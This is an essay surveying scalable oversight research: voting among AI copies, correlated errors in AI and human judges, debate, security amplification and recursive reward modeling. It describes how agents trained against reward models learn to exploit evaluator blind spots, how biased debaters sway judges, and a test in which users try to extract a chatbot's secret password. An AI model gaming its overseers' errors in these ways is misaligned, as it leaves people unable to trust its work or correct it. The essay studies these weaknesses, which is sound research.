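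Voting on each decision means that a training round turns an error rate e into about 30e² + η, where η is again the distillation error. With η = 0.1%, the error settles at 0.103% over repeated rounds if it starts below about 3%. Without voting, it reaches 11.1% after three rounds. Distillation also reduces the computation needed for voting. Nested votes in a decomposition tree triple the work at every level, but here votes are needed only to produce training data, and the trained student answers in a single call.

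However, this calculation again assumes that errors are independent. Voting does not remove a distillation error that all copies of a student share, so that error can keep growing tenfold in each round.

Voting is harder to apply to tasks that require a series of actions. Suppose three agents are rewriting a login system and each has a different design in mind. A vote on the first file commits the group to one agent's design, and if that agent fails later, the other two may not understand the design well enough to take over. Christiano argues that the agents must agree on a plan that any of them could carry out. It would also be enough for any two of them to share a plan, as long as the third could decide between those two if one failed.

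### Whether voting can keep pace

Voting uses time and computation that could have gone into better answers, so it lowers an agent's capability while raising its reliability. Splitting questions among copies does the opposite. Christiano's condition for progress compares the two:

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

One round of splitting increases capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′. One reliability step, such as a vote, reduces capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R.

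Suppose each round of splitting raises capability by three units and multiplies the failure rate by ten, and each vote lowers capability by one unit. If a vote halves the failure rate, restoring the original rate takes an average of log 10/log 2 ≈ 3.3 votes per round. Those votes lower capability by 3.3 units, more than the splitting added, so the agent gets weaker every round. If a vote divides the failure rate by three, an average of 2.1 votes is enough, and the agent gains 0.9 units per round.

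In the best case, votes become more effective as agents become more reliable. A vote that reduces a failure rate of ε to 3ε² divides it by 33 when ε is 1%, and by more than 3,000 when ε is 0.01%. If such votes are possible and the first agents are reliable enough, the condition is almost certain to hold. For the general case, Christiano thought it plausible but far from certain that the condition would hold. He also noted that the reliability of the people involved and of the learning procedure limits how low the failure rate can go.

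*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how well oversight works when weaker systems oversee stronger ones over several levels, and finds the number of levels that gives the best chance of success. Even with that number of levels, the chance in its numerical examples is below 52% when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and lower for even stronger systems. Elo is the rating scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about 91%.

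### Why agents are harder to combine than computers

Engineers can make a calculation more reliable by running it on three computers and taking the majority result. This works because the calculation has one correct result, so all working computers agree. But a question for an agent may have many good answers. Christiano imagined 99 good answers and one bad one, with every agent picking among the 100 at random. If agents can't recognise each other's good answers, voting can't single out the bad one or reduce the failure rate below 1%.

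Unlike a faulty computer, a bad agent also takes part in the discussion and can influence the others. If it is much cleverer than the other two, it may persuade them or hide the harm in its proposal. Even if they reject its proposal, it can decide which of theirs is adopted. Using three agents makes a bad one more likely, since the chance that at least one is bad is about 3ε, compared with ε for a single agent. The scheme therefore requires agents of roughly equal ability.

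The third difference is that agents that have to argue about proposals and criticise them have less time to think about the question itself, whereas an extra computer adds to the cost but leaves the others as much time for the calculation as before. Christiano didn't know whether this loss could be made up.

### A million steps without an error

Voting should work very well on a task without these three difficulties. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. When earlier tests asked leading models to write out the whole solution, their success rate fell to zero beyond five or six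 disks.

Meyerson and colleagues used a separate language model call for each move. The prompt contained the previous move, the current position and a fixed procedure. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model had to return its move and the new position, and both went into the next prompt.

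For each move, the system collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are identical, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of one in 1,000, a million correct moves in a row would be practically impossible without voting. If voting on each move continues until one answer leads by two votes, the chance of a perfect run is 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. Even if one answer in ten were wrong, a lead of eight would give a chance above 95%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. If each call has to produce several moves, the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because votes then count as matching only if the whole sequence is the same.

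The researchers estimated error rates on samples of individual moves, then chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because it was cheap and usually accurate. In two runs on 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong in both. When an answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted, the full system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Typical error rates were around one in 1,000, but answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In the full run, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and discarding suspicious answers made these double errors rarer.

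Some moves remained unusually difficult. One took 18 votes because the model often misread which disk was on top of a peg. In the wrong answers the paper prints, the model chose the same illegal move but wrote down two different new positions. Answers with different positions counted as separate candidates, so the wrong votes were split.

Each move had exactly one correct answer, so the system could count votes by comparing text. The researchers could also compute every correct answer in advance, which let them measure the error rate and set the required lead. Nobody had to work out how to split the task, and each position contained everything the next call needed. The system used no distillation, so a mistake could not become part of a new model. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise attributes the success to splitting the task into single steps and checking each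 one redundantly, although its theory covers strict logical checks, not votes among random samples.

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model choose the splits itself. Agents repeatedly broke a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, and other agents voted on the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers it was given and 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. This is closer to a decomposition tree, but each problem still has only one correct answer.

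### Tasks with many acceptable answers

Practical work rarely includes a vote at every step, and agents working alone correct few of their own mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected human labels for each step in 2,620 runs of AI agents on long tasks. After its first mistake, an agent recovered in only 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%.

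When good answers differ, voters can judge whether a single answer is acceptable. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had one model produce an answer and several independent checkers approve or reject it. If too few approved, the system generated a new answer and repeated the vote. This resembles Christiano's approval vote, but the checkers don't discuss the answer or propose their own.

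In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model ended up with a wrong answer 62 times out of 100. When at least four of six checkers had to approve an answer, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, and an accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. In another test, a customer service bot had to keep a password secret from a user trying to extract it. The bot revealed the password in 11 of 50 unchecked answers and in 3.2% of answers accepted under the same voting rule.

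Watts and Sokol estimate that adding checkers could reduce the failure rate to one in a trillion at 109 to 160 times the basic cost, a long extrapolation from measured failure rates of 3.2% and 15.6%. Their proof that failures fall exponentially with cost requires some good answer to have a higher approval rate than every bad one. Their samples met this condition, but they concede that nobody can guarantee it when the number of possible answers is enormous. If checkers approved a persuasive bad answer more often than any other answer, adding checkers would make it more likely to pass.

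Agreement between complete answers is a poorer guide to correctness on longer tasks. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, studied tasks in which agents work with files and no reference answer is available. When several attempts disagreed, one of them often contained the correct claim, but attempts that agreed could all be wrong. The researchers therefore gave the same model a workspace, tools for finding evidence and reusable instructions for checking claims. On five benchmarks, this method selected better answers than the alternatives they tested. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, note that comparing only final answers discards much of the information in the agents' records of their work.

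Both results are reasons to examine the evidence rather than add more votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) finds that samples from one model often settle on the same wrong answer, and in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates how even a weak correlation between errors limits voting. If each answer is wrong 5.5% of the time and the correlation between errors is 0.12, adding votes cannot bring the failure rate below 0.7% if the errors have a single shared cause. That limit could be as high as 3.1% if the errors are linked in some other way.

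### Whether sound parts make a sound whole

Voting is meant to correct for copies that occasionally fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2018 that an amplified system could go wrong even if every copy in it were sound. In the version he discussed with Christiano, many agents would each work for a day and pass messages, and none would see the whole task.

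Yudkowsky compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows only English follows written rules and produces fluent Chinese. He can't use this ability to order a meal he likes, because he doesn't know what the symbols mean. Similarly, agents who can learn no more than algebra in a day might together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. None of them would understand the method well enough to tell whether the system was using it for good or ill, so their good intentions could not influence the result.

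Christiano replied that he did not assume good parts always make a good whole. He thought AI systems become misaligned because of particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever earns approval. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful search, combine them in ways that introduce none, and repeat. He conceded that the plan fails if well-meaning agents together do such a search without realising it. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can divide up difficult thinking without this happening, and that experiments on concrete tasks could help settle it.

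Voting doesn't answer this objection. If three groups of agents divide a task the same way, they may all carry out the same harmful search and agree on its result. Every subanswer can be correct for the subquestion asked, so making individual copies fail less often doesn't help.

They also disagreed about inexact copies. Yudkowsky accepted that a perfect imitation of a decent person would be equally decent, but thought only a dangerously powerful AI could produce one. He asked how quickly safety declines as the imitation gets worse. A slightly less intelligent copy might be safe, but one that only has to fool a human examiner could have any flaw the examiner can't detect.

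Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic. He hoped that a more capable overseer could inspect a weaker model's reasoning, and that other methods could find the situations where the model would behave worst. The copies could then make many ordinary mistakes without becoming harmful. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either kind of check proved impossible.

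The computation required also limits how much redundancy is practical. An earlier idea was to train a million different models and discard those whose predictions proved false. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal. Three nested three-way votes already multiply the computation by 27, although distillation can confine that increase to training.

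A comment on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics, describes how a small inaccuracy can matter over many rounds. Suppose a person would make an important remark in one round out of 100. A model that always predicts the most likely behaviour would never make the remark, even though its prediction is right 99% of the time. The comment also includes a possible reply, which is that a person who had not yet made the remark would be very likely to make it by the last round, so leaving it out would be a large error that training could correct.

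If the chance stays at 1% in every round, the person, or a model that reproduces this chance exactly, has a 63% probability of making the remark at least once in 100 rounds. A three-way vote over copies of the model would almost eliminate the remark, whether it is a warning or a mistake, because at least two of the three copies would have to make it in the same round. The probability of that is 0.03% in each round and 3% over all 100 rounds.

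## Mistakes that repeat across steps

If three judges each err independently 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three misunderstand the same 10% of questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and so is the majority of 300 such judges. Suppose everyone who reviews the login change believes that a library function rejects sessions with no expiry date, although it accepts them. They will then approve every line that relies on this function, at every leaf where it appears, so splitting the review more finely only adds more wrong approvals.

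Judges often share a weakness without always giving the same answer. Suppose each judge is wrong on 2% of the easy questions, which make up 90% of the total, and on 82% of the hard ones, for an average error of 10%. A majority vote of three judges raises the error on hard questions to 91%, because most judges get them wrong. The error over all questions falls only to 9.3%, and with nine judges it rises again to 9.9%. A very large panel gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, so its error returns to 10%. An overseer who knew only the average error and assumed the judges' mistakes were independent would expect nine judges to have an error of 0.09%.

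### How many independent votes a panel contains

A standard statistical formula measures how much shared errors reduce the information in a panel. If the errors of n judges have an average pairwise correlation c, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent judges. As n grows, this number approaches 1/c, so adding similar judges soon stops helping.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied the formula to AI judges that picked the better of two responses. Their main panel was five small open models, each used with two prompts. The average correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Any number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five.

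Stronger models made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies made little difference to this overlap. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

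The formula describes how much the panel's average error varies, not how often its majority is right. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority of just GPT, Claude and Grok. Majority verdicts can even get worse while the measured correlation falls, if the errors are concentrated in a smaller group of judges.

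*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the accuracy of a panel of nine models from seven families with the accuracy expected if their errors were independent. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

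The best single model did as well as the whole panel. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights. Some of the models' errors may be defensible readings, since people also disagreed about many of the items. But an overseer who treated a unanimous verdict as nearly certain would still have been badly overconfident about what most people would say.

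### Failures that an optimiser can find

A shared mistake does more harm if something is searching for it. Christiano's reliability amplification, a voting scheme for agents that fail occasionally, does not help with an input on which every copy fails. He treated such inputs as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. A system that fails on only one input in a trillion might look safe in any random test. But if another system is trained to win its approval, that training searches for inputs that produce approval, and it may find the one on which the first system fails.

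Christiano proposed measuring security by how hard it is to find a bad input, rather than by how common bad inputs are. Security amplification should multiply this difficulty in each round, because adding a fixed amount would be too slow. If the difficulty doubled each round, finding a bad input would be about a thousand times harder after ten rounds.

Meta-execution is a proposed method that keeps any one copy of the agent from seeing the whole input. For example, an agent might fail whenever it encounters the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, a copy receives a message only as a list of references to words. Other copies hold the individual words and answer questions about them. Together, the copies can work out what the message means without any of them reading all of it.

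An attacker can no longer insert the phrase directly and has to manipulate the copies into writing it to each other. The copies make this difficult by varying their wording at random. It is essential that the defence works without anyone knowing the dangerous phrase, because people who knew all the weak spots could remove them directly and wouldn't need the defence.

Misleading arguments are harder to handle, because someone eventually has to judge whether they are sound. Christiano suggested evaluating an argument in small steps, then examining a summary of that evaluation to check whether, for example, a conclusion followed from its two premises and whether the steps should have been convincing. A false argument that survived every such review would defeat the method no matter how many rounds it ran. He found it hard to think of a plausible example, and suspected that people might be right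 to accept an argument this robust.

The method also requires an agent that is already fairly hard to fool, and it can't remove weak spots that training introduces. Christiano later added that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still considered the general approach plausible.

### Assuming that the judge is sometimes always wrong

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, published by Geoffrey Irving of AISI in May 2025, makes the problem more precise by modeling the judge as a random function H. H draws its answer to each question from a probability distribution, since a person may answer the same question differently on different days. The overseeing procedure is a program M that can query H, usually by working through a decomposition tree and consulting H at the leaves. M(H) is the verdict from running the whole tree, and debate is a way to reach that verdict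 without running all of it.

For this to be useful, M(H) has to be safe despite the judge's errors. M can average out random errors by querying the judge enough times, but it can avoid systematic ones only by reaching its verdict through other questions. Irving considers this a demanding requirement. In practice, he expects to start with a procedure that would be safe if the judge made no errors, or only random ones. The next step is to find a believable limit on the judge's errors and modify the procedure so that it is safe within that limit.

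He suggests a limit under which H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and no one knows which ones. This fraction is measured over some distribution μ, whereas ε previously meant the chance of an error at a single leaf.

His modified debate lets the opponent use this limit in full. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob first chooses a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable. When the judge answers a marked question, Bob may replace the answer with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her claim has an argument that holds whichever questions Bob marks and however he changes the answers.

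Suppose Alice's case for the login change rests only on reading the date comparison. Bob can win by marking questions of that kind. Her case is stronger if it also rests on a test login with an expired session and on records of how the system handled old sessions in a trial. Bob then has to mark all three kinds of question, which may exceed his allowance.

Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so Irving proposes using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, instead. The system asks Cliff whether to reject a question and resets him after each answer, which keeps the answers consistent. Before the debate, it samples questions from μ to check that Cliff does not reject too many. The main difficulty is that Cliff has to work out a good strategy in advance. Irving considered building the strategy gradually along the tree, but different branches may contain overlapping questions, so he can't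 simply give each branch its own share of the allowed rejections.

The choice of μ matters because an opponent may steer the debate towards unusual questions. Irving points out that one can always see which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, whereas the distribution of ordinary questions may be unknown. Whichever μ is used, the limit on the error rate is still an assumption.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked in a comment how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the relevant questions have no known answers against which to check the judge. Irving offered two options. Where more time and expertise produce more accurate answers, one can compare the judge's usual answers with these better ones, but this requires knowing μ, which he admitted is hard. The second option, which he conceded "isn't amazing", is for the overseer to raise ε until the system stops making progress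 on useful work, then lower it a little.

The first option would miss any mistake that experts share with ordinary judges. The second shows how much error the procedure can tolerate but gives no evidence about how much the judge errs.

Dai also asked which claims have arguments this robust, and gave an analogy that suggests there may be few. In the analogy, the human judge is replaced with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. To attack a claim about one program, Bob only has to mark the questions relevant to it, a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Alice then loses unless she can prove the claim without the oracle. Irving's reply did not address this analogy. If it carries over to human judges, specialised subjects would be the most exposed, because they make up a small share of ordinary questions.

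### Correct answers that do not add up

Combining answers can also introduce repeated mistakes, even when every answer is correct. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research into whether the next AI system is safe, and someone then has to combine the results into one overall estimate of the risk. They worry that the uncertainties in the results are linked, as in the example of ten papers based on one doubtful theory. The agents share weights and training data, the human reviewers share biases, and the studies share methods and assumptions.

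Treating tests based on the same theory as independent evidence can greatly understate the risk. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and it passes ten tests that a safe system always passes. There is a 20% chance that the theory behind the tests is wrong, in which case an unsafe system also passes them all. If the theory is right, an unsafe system passes each test with probability one-third. One pass lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to 32%. Treating all ten passes as independent evidence of this strength would lower it to about 0.05%. The correct figure is 17%, and further tests based on the same theory cannot bring it below one in six.

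Every test result in this example is correct, so checking the leaves would not reveal the mistake. The same mistake recurs wherever someone combines such results in this way.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that recursive reward modeling and debate have no good way to handle mistakes that repeat across steps. Debate typically turns a claim into a deductive argument, which is sound if each step is sound. A risk estimate combines probabilities, and the result depends on how they are related. Asking a subquestion, such as whether two studies use the same technique, would catch the obvious links. Other links are unknown, and some don't show up when studies are compared two at a time. For example, the results of two fair coin tosses and whether they match are independent in every pair, but any two of these facts determine the third. The links can also change abruptly if a new system gains an ability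 that many earlier studies assumed it lacked.

Relying on a few key studies would make the combination easier, but then someone would have to trust the agent that selected them. The researchers suggest testing a method in which one agent produces a small set of new studies that capture the findings of a large body of work. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from this set, and its success would determine the score. The researchers' argument concerns existing protocols and does not show that a better one is impossible.

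### Judges who have seen the AI's answer

Human judges can make the same mistake because they all start from the same AI's answer. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own probability for each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

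Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%. Participants with the research questions scored 73%, and those without them scored 74%. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a second wave of participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. Their confidence did rise less when GPT-4 was wrong, so the research was of some use.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. A participant who confirmed one true detail in the AI's reasoning, for instance, may have trusted its conclusion more as a result. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the evidence people could find online was itself misleading.

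An extra group of ten people did the research without any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Scores in this group had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 in the group that saw only GPT-4's answer. If every question had been equally difficult, chance alone would have produced a spread of about 6 points in the GPT-4 group. Its narrower spread suggests that its members tended to miss the same questions, which is when a vote helps least. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

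In a smaller study, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. Their final accuracy was 71%, below the model's 75% alone. Half of them first read arguments for both answers, which made no significant difference overall, but those participants did better on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to these simple methods and are only weak evidence about the prospects of recursive oversight in general.

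### Whether debate corrects a mistaken belief

Debate gives the judge a reason to doubt the first answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough to overcome an existing belief. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the people began with a mistaken general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. In the basic experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

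Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. When a single AI argued for an assigned answer, which was as likely to be false as true, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The two groups started from different levels, so the changes are not directly comparable. After the debate, readers were still wrong 42% of the time on questions where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

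Voting helped these human judges. The majority's accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65% with votes weighted by the judges' stated confidence. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

People still share weaknesses that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. This moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. They kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the 8.6 points are the effect of manipulation that had already had some success.

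Judges in the same study were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is weaker evidence, because each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order and some stories may have been easier than others. If the order does matter, reversing it for half the judges would at least keep it from biasing them all in the same direction.

Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested. When judges were not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. When told to judge from a mistaken point of view, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. A model that kept its mistaken view may only have been following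 its instructions. The better models also probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debates.

Panels of identical AI judges did not correct the errors either. When most of a panel had received the same false belief, the vote preserved it, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement. Discussion could make matters worse. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58% to 64%, but because both models and personas varied, their effects can't be separated.

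## Errors in evaluators trained with the help of other evaluators

In recursive reward modeling, a person's mistaken judgment becomes training data for a reward model. That model scores thousands of attempts by the next agent, which then helps people judge a more capable agent. A small bias in one helper agent can therefore affect every evaluator trained after it.

### How a biased helper changes the next reward

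Suppose an assistant that looks for security problems was trained on people's ratings of its reports. The raters marked down any warning they couldn't confirm, and most of those warnings concerned timing, such as two requests reaching the server at almost the same moment. The first reward model learned this preference, and the assistant learned to leave timing problems out of its reports, which are otherwise very good.

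A reviewer now uses these reports to rate complete login systems. The reviewer gives a system with a timing flaw the rating it would deserve without the flaw, so the second reward model learns not to penalize timing flaws. The agent that writes login systems trains against this reward model. If dropping the protection against simultaneous requests makes logins faster, and speed raises the score, the agent will learn to drop it. When the same agent later helps to review a payment system, its training has not taught it to report timing flaws.

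Errors spread at random do less harm than errors concentrated on one kind of work, as in Christiano's argument about agents that learn from rewards. Suppose a protected system deserves a score of 0.9 and gets it. An unprotected system deserves 0.3, but when the helper misses the flaw, it scores 0.95 because it is faster. Its average exceeds 0.9 only if the helper misses the flaw more than 92% of the time. If the helper usually notices the flaw but misses one rare variant 95% of the time, a system with that variant averages 0.918 and becomes the agent's best choice.

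Before training, the variant might appear in one login system in 1,000 and cause a wrong verdict in fewer than 0.1% of reviews. After training, it may appear in almost every login system. When ten subanswers must all be right, one level of a decomposition tree raises an error rate of 0.1% to about 1%. Training against a reward can raise the same rate to nearly 100% in one level, because the agent's work is no longer a sample of ordinary work.

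The amount of optimisation matters as well as the number of levels. An agent might write N candidate systems and submit the one with the highest score. If each candidate independently has a probability f of exploiting a mistake in the reward model and outscoring all sound ones, the submitted system is flawed with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. With f = 0.1%, that is 9.5% for 100 candidates and 63% for 1,000, so an agent that searches more can do worse under the same evaluator. The same formula gives the probability of error in a tree where every leaf must be right, with N as the number of leaves.

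*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes what usually happens during training against a fixed reward model. The learned reward keeps rising, while true quality improves for a time and then often declines. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Leike and colleagues reproduce an early example from Atari games, in which an agent was trained from scratch against a frozen reward model. The agent's estimated reward kept rising, but its actual game score collapsed.

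### What the proposal assumes

Recursive reward modeling relies on two assumptions that Leike and colleagues state. The first is that a model can learn what users want accurately enough. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They make an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, because checking a yes-or-no answer, for example, may be as hard as finding it. They expect the second assumption to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. The experiments of Recchia and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because people who read GPT-4's reasoning and then did their own research were no more accurate than GPT-4 itself.

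The second assumption is also the reason to expect helpers' tasks to get simpler. But a helper can still make mistakes on an easier task, and the assumption does not limit how much harm those mistakes do one level up.

Levels of reward modeling are analogous to quantifiers in logic. With one level, the user looks for a piece of work x that passes a test. With two, the user looks for an x that passes the test whatever the helper says about it. Leike and colleagues write this as ∃x∀y φ(x, y), meaning there is an x such that, for every y, the test φ succeeds. Here x might be a login system and y an attack on it. Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every". But a real helper doesn't try every attack, and if it overlooks the one that works, the user has established only that the system withstands the attacks the helper reported.

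Leike and colleagues left open whether errors accumulate, but they suggested some ways to dampen them, including using groups of agents and training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. They also recommended collecting feedback while the agent trains. New ratings of the agent's latest work can expose loopholes the agent has found, which the reward model can't learn from if it is frozen.

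### Whether new feedback stops over-optimisation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated feedback on language models. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of reward modeling that developers commonly use for chatbots.) In each of four rounds, the current language model wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a "gold" reward model standing in for human evaluators picked the better of each pair, a new reward model learned from these choices, and the language model trained against the new reward model. The researchers also used the gold model as their standard of true quality throughout training. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the language model had 410 million.

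In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once training moved the model far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, models that restarted from the original version in every round kept positive gold scores at the same distance. The gap between the learned reward and the gold score narrowed from round to round, so over-optimisation fell instead of building up. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four.

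The result depended on how the rounds were connected. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked best, and restarting the language model from its original version was the most reliable way to begin a round. When the model instead continued from its previous version, it over-optimised again in the second round, and better feedback in later rounds did not undo what it had learned. Its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped little when they were small but more when they were larger.

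The improvement relied on a fixed evaluator. The gold model scored the newest responses directly in every round, so a response that exploited the learned reward model got a low rating in the next round's data. Above the first level, recursive reward modeling has no such evaluator, because the ratings come from a person who relies on the previous helper. If that helper leaves out timing flaws, the new ratings will miss them too, and collecting more ratings will only make the next reward model more confident in the same mistake. Wolf and colleagues show that new feedback can correct a reward model's mistakes, but their experiment did not include mistakes by the evaluator providing that feedback.

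### What a person at each level can catch

A person who rates the work at every level might stop inherited errors. Suppose each level multiplies the errors from below by g, the person catches a share c of them, and the level adds new errors at a rate η. The error rate at level k is then at most

eₖ = η + (1 − c)g eₖ₋₁.

The total error levels off only if (1 − c)g is below 1. With g = 4, the person has to catch more than three-quarters of the inherited errors. If each level adds 1%, the total levels off at 5% when the person catches 80% of them, but the inherited part doubles at every level when the person catches only half. The share caught, c, is also likely to fall during training, because only the errors that the person catches lower the reward.

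A person can catch an inherited error only by looking at something other than the helper's report, such as the code, a test run or the result of using the system. Someone who sees only the report can judge whether the rating fits it, but will pass on its omissions.

The main early experiment with recursive reward modeling used raters of the second kind. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike and Christiano, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book, usually after three levels of combining. People wrote summaries or chose the better of two at sampled points in this tree of summaries, and the model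 learned from both.

The method saved a lot of time. Reading a book took a person over 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it on a seven-point scale. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a six and over 15% got a five, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people.

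Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than the model's work at any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors, since the final summary reflects the mistakes made at every level. But the raters also applied different standards. Those rating a single step compared the summary only with the text the model had received, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries, while those rating the final summary had read the book. Part of the drop may therefore come from errors that were already present at earlier steps but that the raters of those steps could not detect.

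A model's error on one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* shows how this can happen. A man asks the main character for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that he means a dance. The model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A rater one level up would see a clear, plausible statement about a proposal and reward a summary that repeated it.

Wu and colleagues considered letting raters consult the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, but the models of the time could not process enough text, and the change would have complicated the work. Consulting the book would help with garbled summaries, but the marriage proposal is neither confusing nor contradictory, so a rater would have no reason to look it up unless some checks were random.

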